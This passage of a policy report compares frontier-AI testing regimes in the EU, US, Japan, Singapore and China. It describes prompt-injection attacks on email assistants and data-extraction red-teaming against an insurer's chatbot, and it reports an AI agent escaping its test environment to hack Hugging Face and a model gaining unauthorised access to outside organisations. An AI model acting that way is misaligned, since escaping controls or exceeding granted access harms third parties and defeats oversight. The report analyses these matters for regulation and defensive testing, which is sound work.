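- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the AI Office asks
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had

Under Measure 7.4, the provider attaches any available reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explains why it used none.

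This is far more useful to a second reader than the Hiroshima questionnaire. It includes most of what Chouldechova and colleagues thought was needed to compare two attack success rates, and the samples let officials check the scoring for themselves.

The public gets much less under Measure 10.2, which provides for a summary with sensitive details removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still counts this as a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework and many documents released with models left out safety evaluations.

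### The code, a harmonised standard, or neither

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A provider that does not sign the code of practice has the same duty under Article 55. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", so it can design its own tests but must persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

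The Commission could still find that a company had broken the law even if the company had signed a code of practice and followed every measure in it. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

A harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of conformity, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations", so a standard on testing for biological risk would not cover testing for cyberattack risk. Any harmonised standard would also have to be European and written at the Commission's request. A developer that followed an international red-teaming standard from ISO would get no presumption unless European bodies adopted it through this procedure. Until a harmonised standard for Article 55 exists, providers have to use the code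 of practice or show by other means that they comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

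The AI Office began by sending providers formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

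That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In September, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

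Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Only questions and warnings have been reported so far, but outside testing was among the first subjects the AI Office raised.

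Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One obvious reason for doubt is the Act's exclusion for models still in development. Signatories of the code have a weaker case for relying on that exclusion, because they recognised that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 55. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for biometric identification. These rules, which address vulnerability to attack among other things, will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. They also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice binding approval, and now require it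 to publish an assessment of whether each code is adequate.

### Objections on cost and secrecy

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. They warn that such costs encourage companies to look for ways around the rules. But the estimates cover the Act in general, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model under Article 55.

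For a company that can afford to train such a model, holding back a release for twenty business days while competitors ship theirs may matter more than the cost of testing. The code exempts similarly safe models, lightens reporting for smaller firms and encourages companies to share test methods and infrastructure. But none of these provisions shortens the testing of a new and more capable model, where testing has the most value.

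The risk of leaks is the more difficult objection. A Model Report that includes the results of biological weapons tests would be valuable to a terrorist, and the AI Office receives it without redactions unless national security law requires them. Article 55 binds officials to confidentiality, including on trade secrets. External evaluators must have information security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. These rules reduce the danger, but every additional copy or tester creates another chance of a leak. This is also a reason to run a dangerous test once and share the result, if the authorities can agree on how.

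### Would a test done for a foreign authority count?

Neither the Act nor the code has a provision on this exact question, but several provisions cover closely related ones. The first five rows below are from the code.

| Provision | Wording | What it lets a provider reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (c) | Signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" | Earlier assessments that still fit the model's risks |
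| Recital (d) | Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" | Methods from a standard, as far as it covers the code's provisions |
| Measure 2.1 | Information from initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office" | Information from bodies such as the international network of AI safety institutes, for identifying risks |
| Commitment 7 | Information already given to the AI Office "in other reports and/or notifications" | Only what the AI Office has already received |
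| Measure 7.4 | "any available reports" from external evaluators | An outside evaluator's report, as an attachment |
| Article 55(2) of the Act | "alternative adequate means of compliance" | Potentially any evidence, if the Commission finds it adequate |

Recital (c) looks the most promising. Measure 1.2 repeats the idea, excusing providers from duplicating "parts of the model's previous systemic risk assessments". But Samwald and colleagues define a systemic risk assessment by the code's own steps, so on a strict reading only work done under the code qualifies. Their instruction to interpret the code by its purpose supports a looser reading, under which an equally good test for a British or Japanese institute would also qualify. The AI Office has to choose between these readings, and a provider that guesses wrong may have to test again.

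The two-month test of an unreleased model for help with biological weapons, which suited both the UK guidance and the Hiroshima code, would also meet many of the EU code's terms. The risk is on the fixed list, and the testers had enough time and a version without safeguards. Appendix 3.5 does not require evaluators to be in the EU, so a foreign government institute could qualify if it had the expertise and was independent of the developer's money and control. It could also send details of its access and resources directly to the AI Office under Measure 7.3.

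The provider would still need to run another test with the safeguards on, because a test with them off cannot show whether they work. It would also need the scoring method and the random samples, which the institute might not have kept or might refuse to release. Measure 7.7 would let the provider black out the results if national security law required it, but the AI Office would then have a report without the evidence. The AI Office could accept the package, ask for more or evaluate the model itself.

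A provider can therefore submit a foreign test as evidence but not as a clearance. A Hiroshima report is even less useful because it usually contains no test results.

Article 55 has no rule for recognising other people's tests of frontier models, although EU law has recognition rules in other areas. The European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus treats some high-risk systems as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if they meet the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products. The AI Act itself lets testing bodies from outside the EU assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU (Article 39). The EU's rules on red-teaming banks also include a recognition procedure. The AI Office has so few evaluators that it would have good reason to use other people's tests of frontier models.

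Test evidence may be easier to share from the EU than to bring into it. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, though those regulators need not accept what they receive. When the code appeared, CSET suggested that it might shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide, and there are some signs of this. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's terms for outside testing with the practice of eight developers, three of them Chinese. The testing organisation METR (2025) has also published a free template for a safety framework, designed to satisfy both the EU code and a Californian law. A company can adapt the template for both places, but it still has to run the tests and get each authority to accept them.

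## The United States: a federal definition withdrawn and state laws in its place

The United States had an official definition of AI red-teaming for less than fifteen months. President Joe Biden put it in an executive order on 30 October 2023, within days of the British and G7 texts, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York then passed their own laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed three bills that would bring back federal rules. Even a developer that sells only to Americans has had to follow successive sets of rules, and from January 2027 it will have to comply with two states' laws at once.

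### What the 2023 order required

Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weaknesses. Testers often work with the developer and under controlled conditions. Dedicated red teams "most often" do the work, using adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

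The words "most often" made the definition unusually wide. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that the definition was not limited to security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. A scored set of questions that exposed biased answers could have counted as red-teaming under this definition, while the UK government would have called the same exercise a model evaluation.

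The duties fell on companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's later threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³.

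Biden told the Commerce Department to make these companies report their red-team results to the federal government, using powers from the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the national defence. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for the tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
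- finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication

In the interim, companies had to report any tests they ran, but they did not have to run any. Under NIST's guidelines, they would have reported results from tests based on the same guidance to the same government, making the results much easier to compare than they are under the Hiroshima code.

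Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The federal definition, the duty to report red-team results and the instruction for NIST to write red-teaming guidelines all lapsed with it. The order also no longer gave officials a right to see the results of tests that companies had already run.

### What federal guidance remains

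NIST wrote its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) under Biden's order, but the profile outlasted the order. It is a voluntary supplement to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and several other countries have matched their own guides to that framework. The profile describes red-teaming as an evolving practice for finding out how a model could behave badly and for stress-testing its safeguards. Red teams may consist of members of the public, experts, a mix of both, or people working alongside AI. The profile suggests testing for attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions could make an email assistant act against its user's interests.

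NIST also advises organisations to check that testers did not help develop the model they are testing, and to analyse red-team results further before acting on them. But its profile sets no minimum testing time, pass mark or standard report, so two companies could both follow it and produce results that nobody could compare.

NIST's 2026 draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations. Shared practices for these tests would make scores easier to compare, and the international network of AI safety institutes has built on the draft. The draft leaves out red-teaming in which people adapt their tactics to a model's responses. American guidance is therefore most detailed for the tests that are easiest to repeat, and much less detailed for red-teaming.

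The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was set up under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with it in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews before release in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for the same body. The White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A foreign authority deciding whether to rely on CAISI's tests would want to know who can influence those tests.

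By then Trump had partly reversed course. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the change largely to Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, Trump ordered agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)). Developers can give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

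Secrecy makes sense here because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But secrecy also makes the results very hard to reuse, because the EU's AI Office expects to see how testers ran and scored each test, and a developer can't hand over details that the US government has classified.

A voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 also introduces outside checks, giving the companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that it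 carries no penalty for missing the date.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, but neither mentions red-teaming.

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have begun to. A company that merely builds an email assistant on somebody else's model is outside both laws. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, how it:

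- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- reviews its assessments and safeguards before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards

The developer chooses the tests, but it can face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework. This gives a cautious company lawyer a good reason to prefer vague wording, such as a promise to consult experts where appropriate, which commits the developer to almost nothing, over a promise to give outsiders two months to test whether each model can help with biological weapons. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

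Both states define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Information available in much the same form elsewhere does not count, so a red team that gets a model to repeat a textbook on pathogens has not found a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. Neither law covers the biased outputs in Biden's definition or the large-scale manipulation in the EU code.

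A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must say what kind of information it removed and why. Neither state requires the attack success rates, testing time or sample outputs that would let a reader judge the tests. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with the EU's disclosures, which go directly to regulators.

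A large developer could lawfully report that no outsiders took part, and legislators chose to allow this. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual third-party audits from 2030, late enough to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final RAISE Act also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, California may catch only fairly egregious violations. That seems right for testing, because an official who sees only the company's summary has little chance of spotting a weak test.

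New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's SB 53 more closely. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats much of SB 53 word for word, with some differences.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
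| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing it or having good reason to believe it |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
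| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add disclosure duties | None for the Office of Emergency Services | The new office can consider further reporting and publication rules |

The last row could matter most for red-teaming. New York's office could ask for details that California does not, such as how long testers had, and the two states' requirements would begin to differ without a vote in either legislature.

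### When a federal or foreign framework counts

Both states have a clause that lets a developer comply by following federal rules, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. In California, it works like this:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.
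2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply through the designated document.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with its incident-reporting section as far as the developer meets the federal standard. If the developer fails to meet it, it breaks California law.
4. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

New York's clause is nearly the same, except that when the developer sends a report to the federal authorities, it must also send a copy to the state. In both states, the clause can make voluntary federal guidance binding on a company that opts in.

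Neither clause extends to testing, frameworks or transparency reports, and neither covers foreign law. If CAISI tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, its report would not release the developer from any duty to assess that risk or publish a summary. Nor would a Model Report written for the EU.

In practice, though, a developer can run the EU code's tests once and use the results in both states, mostly because the states require so little. Neither state prescribes a method, and both expect frameworks to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The developer can therefore write the EU code's tests into its framework and publish a summary in a form that satisfies both states. A summary written for California would not satisfy the AI Office, because it lacks most of what the office needs.

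The rules for disclosing the results of the biological weapons test have changed since 2023, though the test itself could have stayed the same. Under Biden's order, the results would have gone to the federal government. In 2025, after the order was revoked, a developer could keep them private or share them by agreement. In 2026, California began to require a public summary from large developers, and New York will require one from January.

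### Three bills in Congress

In June 2026, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would have set national standards for independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

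By December the political mood had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws, and calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| Proposal | Who would test models | What would depend on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models |
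| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Whether a model meets government safety standards before internal or external use |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to restoring what lapsed in 2025, and would go well beyond it. Officials would test models themselves, whereas Biden's order only gave them the companies' test results. The bill would also cover models that a company uses only internally. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

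None of the three is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unpassed bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

### One federal rule or stricter states

Trump has wanted to curb state AI laws since before the RAISE Act became law. In December 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", arguing that the country should not have "50 discordant State ones" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overturning these laws depends on the courts or Congress.

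The demands of red-teaming are a stronger reason for a single federal rule than the number of states is. Judging a red-team test for nuclear or biological weapons risks takes expertise and classified information that a state emergency office is unlikely to have. Foreign policy is another reason. States need the consent of Congress to make binding agreements with foreign powers, so if the EU ever recognises American red-team tests, it will almost certainly do so through the federal government.

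The strongest objection to overriding state laws is that there is no federal testing rule to replace them. Overriding them first would leave developers with only voluntary agreements and a nonbinding accord, and the last set of federal duties was withdrawn in a day. New York has also shown that states can align their laws without federal help. This objection is convincing against the three-year override in the June draft if nothing equally strong came with it, but much less so against an act of Congress that imposed real testing duties, because a president could not revoke it alone.

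Some lawmakers want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican colleague Celeste Maloy wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). AI changes faster than Congress legislates, and a state that required outside red teams could find out whether enough qualified testers exist before the whole country depended on them.

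However, developers usually release a model nationwide, so the strictest state would in effect set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. If several states demanded their own approved testers, a developer might have to run the same test several times. California's legislators evidently accepted this reasoning within their own state, because SB 53 overrides any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025.

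Differences between state laws have so far added little to the cost of red-teaming, because a large developer can run one set of tests and publish nearly the same documents for California and New York. Costs would rise if states began to prescribe different tests or testers, and a federal minimum alone would not prevent that. The two states could avoid much of the added cost by extending their incident-reporting clauses to testing. A state could then require more than the federal government does while accepting a federal test for whatever that test already covered.

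## National testing guides in Japan, Singapore and China, and the tables that link them

California and New York let developers choose their own tests. Public bodies in Japan, Singapore and China have written much more detailed guidance. Japan's AI Safety Institute sets out a procedure, a Singaporean agency concentrates on finished applications, and China's standards bodies set minimum scores. Governments have also published crosswalks that link some Asian documents to American guidance, partly to make it cheaper for companies to follow both.

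### Japan's 15 steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is a voluntary manual for companies that build or provide systems based on large language models. The institute revised it in March 2025 after red-teaming a system that looks up documents before it answers.

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Planning | 1. Decide to launch a red team. 2. Find the budget and people. 3. Write the plan. 4. Prepare the test environment. 5. Agree whom to alert if something breaks. |
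| Attack | 6. Develop risk scenarios. 7. Develop attack scenarios. 8. Carry out the attacks. 9. Keep records. 10. Close temporary accounts and restore any defences. |
| Follow-up | 11. Analyse the results. 12. Write a report and let stakeholders review it. 13. Write a final report on the business impact. 14. Plan and make improvements. 15. Check that they worked. |

Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions by looking up their policies in a database. In step 6, the red team writes risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong, where in the system it could happen and how much damage it would do. One scenario might be that the chatbot reveals a customer's medical history to a stranger. The institute wants the scenarios to cover seven subjects, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security.

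In step 7, the team turns each risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios, which describe where an attacker would get in, which version of the system they would attack and which techniques they would combine. For a leak like this one, the institute suggests three checks. The team first checks whether the database holds more personal information than it needs. A tester then poses as a customer and tries to get the language model to disclose that customer's details. If this works, the team checks whether the details also get past the filter on the chatbot's answers.

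Keeping risk scenarios separate from attack scenarios makes the risk scenarios easier to reuse. A leak of medical histories would harm customers in any country where the insurer operates, so a regulator abroad could adopt that risk scenario unchanged. The attack scenarios depend on the database, the filters and the latest attack techniques, so the insurer would need new ones when these changed.

The attacks in step 8 begin with many known prompts, usually sent by automated tools. Experts check the apparent successes by hand because the tools report many false ones. They then adapt the prompts that worked to the system's weaknesses and use them against the whole system. The institute insists on testing the whole system because a well-tested model from an outside supplier does not guarantee a secure product. The insurer therefore couldn't rely only on tests that the model's developer had run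 for the EU.

In step 3, the institute advises the team to collect the results of red-teaming by other organisations, along with technical information about the system. The team could therefore use the results of a foreign test to plan its own attacks, though the institute never suggests that the test could replace them.

The people who plan the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the system, but they can work for the same company. The institute recommends outsiders mainly where the company lacks the expertise. It sets no pass mark, but it tells testers to decide in advance what counts as success and how many times to try each attack, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

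The report in step 12 would be very useful to a second authority. For each successful attack, it contains the prompts and responses, the testers' reasons for counting it as a success, and the conditions under which it worked. This covers much of what Chouldechova and colleagues thought necessary for comparing results. But the institute wants companies to guard the report closely, and does not ask them to send it to a regulator.

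### Singapore's tests for applications and agents

Singapore's main guidance comes from a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide to testing an application before it goes live. It draws on a pilot of real-world testing with more than 30 companies.

IMDA concentrates on five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The list omits weapons and loss of control, two of the four fixed risks in the EU code. A company first decides which of the five risks matter for its application and sets its own thresholds for acceptable results. It then runs the tests and compares the results with those thresholds.

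IMDA recommends two kinds of test. Output testing checks only what the application produces, as a user would see it. Component testing examines the application's parts to find out why something went wrong. If an email with hidden instructions makes an email assistant leak a password, output testing reveals the leak. Component testing can then show whether a filter let the email through or the assistant's standing instructions were too weak.

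Companies can use both benchmarks and red-teaming. IMDA sees benchmarks as a standard way to measure an application against known reference points, and red-teaming as a way to find blind spots and probe the weaknesses that benchmarks reveal. The British government did not give the two methods separate roles in 2023.

IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all applications, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. This is sensible, but it means a foreign authority learns very little from a pass unless the company also discloses its threshold.

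IMDA also recommends different benchmarks for different places. For content that is socially harmful or illegal in a Western context, it suggests an existing benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. In January 2026 it was still developing separate ones for Singapore and for Southeast Asia. A chatbot could do well on the Western questions and still repeat an insult that only Singaporeans would recognise, so a second test in Singapore would be useful. IMDA recommends no common benchmark for data leaks, because the test depends on what data the application can reach.

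The agency's public exercises have also moved from testing models to testing applications. In 2024, IMDA organised a red-teaming challenge on harmful stereotypes in language models, in English and regional languages. In the 2026 challenge, which was also multilingual, more than 80 experts competed to extract confidential data from applications.

Software may do more than shared guidance to make tests comparable. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot with IMDA, offers a free testing tool called Moonshot, and Japan's institute includes it in its own list of red-teaming tools. A company could therefore run the same prompts for both countries and keep the same logs. Moonshot's grades are less reliable for comparing tests. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, Moonshot rates an application from A to E, but the user chooses the number of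 prompts, and at least one test needs another language model as a judge. Two applications could therefore both earn an A after tests of very different lengths.

Agents act on a user's behalf, so they need a different kind of test. An email assistant with permission to send messages could summarise an inbox perfectly while forwarding a password to a stranger, and a tester who scored only the summary would miss the leak. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched at Davos in January, offers voluntary guidance on agents. The law firm CMS, in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, says companies should test before deployment whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with unexpected conditions.

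IMDA also wants companies to release agents gradually and keep monitoring them, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm. Some evidence about an agent's safety therefore arrives only after release, so the pre-release report that most frameworks ask for would not contain it. The May 2026 update added case studies on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers and people's tendency to trust automated decisions too readily (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Singapore has also tested agents jointly with Korea.

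### China's minimum scores

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the registration of services that can shape public opinion, so their providers have a strong reason to follow it. CSET, which published an English translation, says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures, given intense competition among Chinese developers.

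The Standardization Administration of China's standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include copyright breaches, privacy violations and unreliable answers. Under the standard, a provider writes three sets of questions and tests its model on random samples from them.

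| Set of questions | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

Only the 90% figure is in the main text. The other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods, where the standards body also expects providers to update the questions monthly. People must check one sample of 1,000 answers and software must check another, with a 90% pass mark for both.

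The third set includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything or avoid these subjects altogether.

These figures are less comparable than they look, because each provider writes its own questions. The 17 political and discrimination risks need at least 50 questions each, and the other 14 risks need at least 20 each, for a total of 1,130. A provider could make the remaining 870 questions ones that its model handles easily. The model could then give harmful answers to about one in six of the 1,130 required questions and still be likely to pass.

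By the definitions in earlier sections, this is a benchmark rather than a red-team test. Some of the questions may be hostile, but nobody has to change tactics in response to the answers. The standards body addresses attackers elsewhere, telling providers to look for hidden backdoors in the model and to monitor what users type for attempts at manipulation.

### Two tests of the same chatbot

In a hypothetical case, the insurer offers its chatbot in China as well as Japan. In the Chinese test, 940 of the 1,000 sampled answers are clean. The model refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse and refuses only nine of the 300 it should answer, so it passes on all three counts.

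None of this shows that anyone posed as a customer to try to get at the insurer's database. The 31 risks include violations of privacy and misuse of personal information, but 20 questions on each would be enough. If the model failed all 40, a typical sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them, and its score would fall by only two percentage points. A model could therefore score 94% while failing every privacy question.

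The Chinese test also covers a different part of the system. The standards body defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. If the insurer relies on a filter to remove personal details from answers, a test of the direct output can't show whether the filter works. In Japan, testing that filter is one of the three checks for a leak.

Suppose a red team goes through all 15 Japanese steps. It finds the leak, the insurer fixes it, and a second round of attacks fails. The team now has much better evidence about the database, but it has no random sample of 1,000 answers and no 90% score. It may never have asked about incitement to separatism, which is not one of the Japanese institute's seven subjects. If a filter blocked most of the attacks, the team may also not know how often the model itself produced something harmful.

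Japan's procedure does not produce a pass, so a company could find a serious flaw, postpone the fix and still have followed every step. If a company had followed the guide, a Chinese regulator would know that somebody had thought carefully about attacks, but not how safe the chatbot was.

The insurer would need to run both tests, but it could save some work by sharing prompts between them. Its red team could use the Chinese questions among the first prompts in step 8, and add successful attacks from the Japanese test to the next monthly update of the Chinese question set.

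### One row of a crosswalk

NIST publishes a list of crosswalks, which are tables that link other documents to its AI Risk Management Framework. Its staff check submissions against the conditions in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, such as a ban on advertising products. The list includes tables for several ISO standards, and one from NIST (2024) that links the framework to 67 items in a Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI. In 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST also published tables for Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The red-teaming guide takes many of its definitions from those guidelines, but they cover AI management in general, so the tables don't show whether the guide's 15 steps match NIST's framework.

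Singapore has two such tables, both for AI Verify, IMDA's checklist for organisations that want to show they manage AI responsibly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the first, from October 2023, as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. The AI Verify Foundation called it a step towards reducing the cost of meeting multiple requirements, and IMDA announced that the two frameworks "are aligned".

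The 2023 table is too broad to support much of this. NIST (2023) matched one American provision, on having policies and procedures for AI risk, to 17 items in AI Verify, ranging from transparency to human oversight. A company that had completed one of the 17 could not tell from the table how much of the American provision it had met.

The second table, from NIST (2025), is more precise because it matches AI Verify to individual actions in NIST's guidance on generative AI. One row pairs action MS-2.7-007 with AI Verify item Safety 4.1.1. The NIST action is to red-team a system for resistance to attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and for its potential use in attacks on other systems. The AI Verify item belongs to an outcome that Singapore's IMDA words as "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms".

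The row shows that officials in both countries see these provisions as related. If the insurer has red-teamed its chatbot for prompt injection, it can cite the report under Safety 4.1.1 without searching AI Verify for the right place. The report would be decent evidence of a safety test, though a single exercise does not show that the insurer tests regularly.

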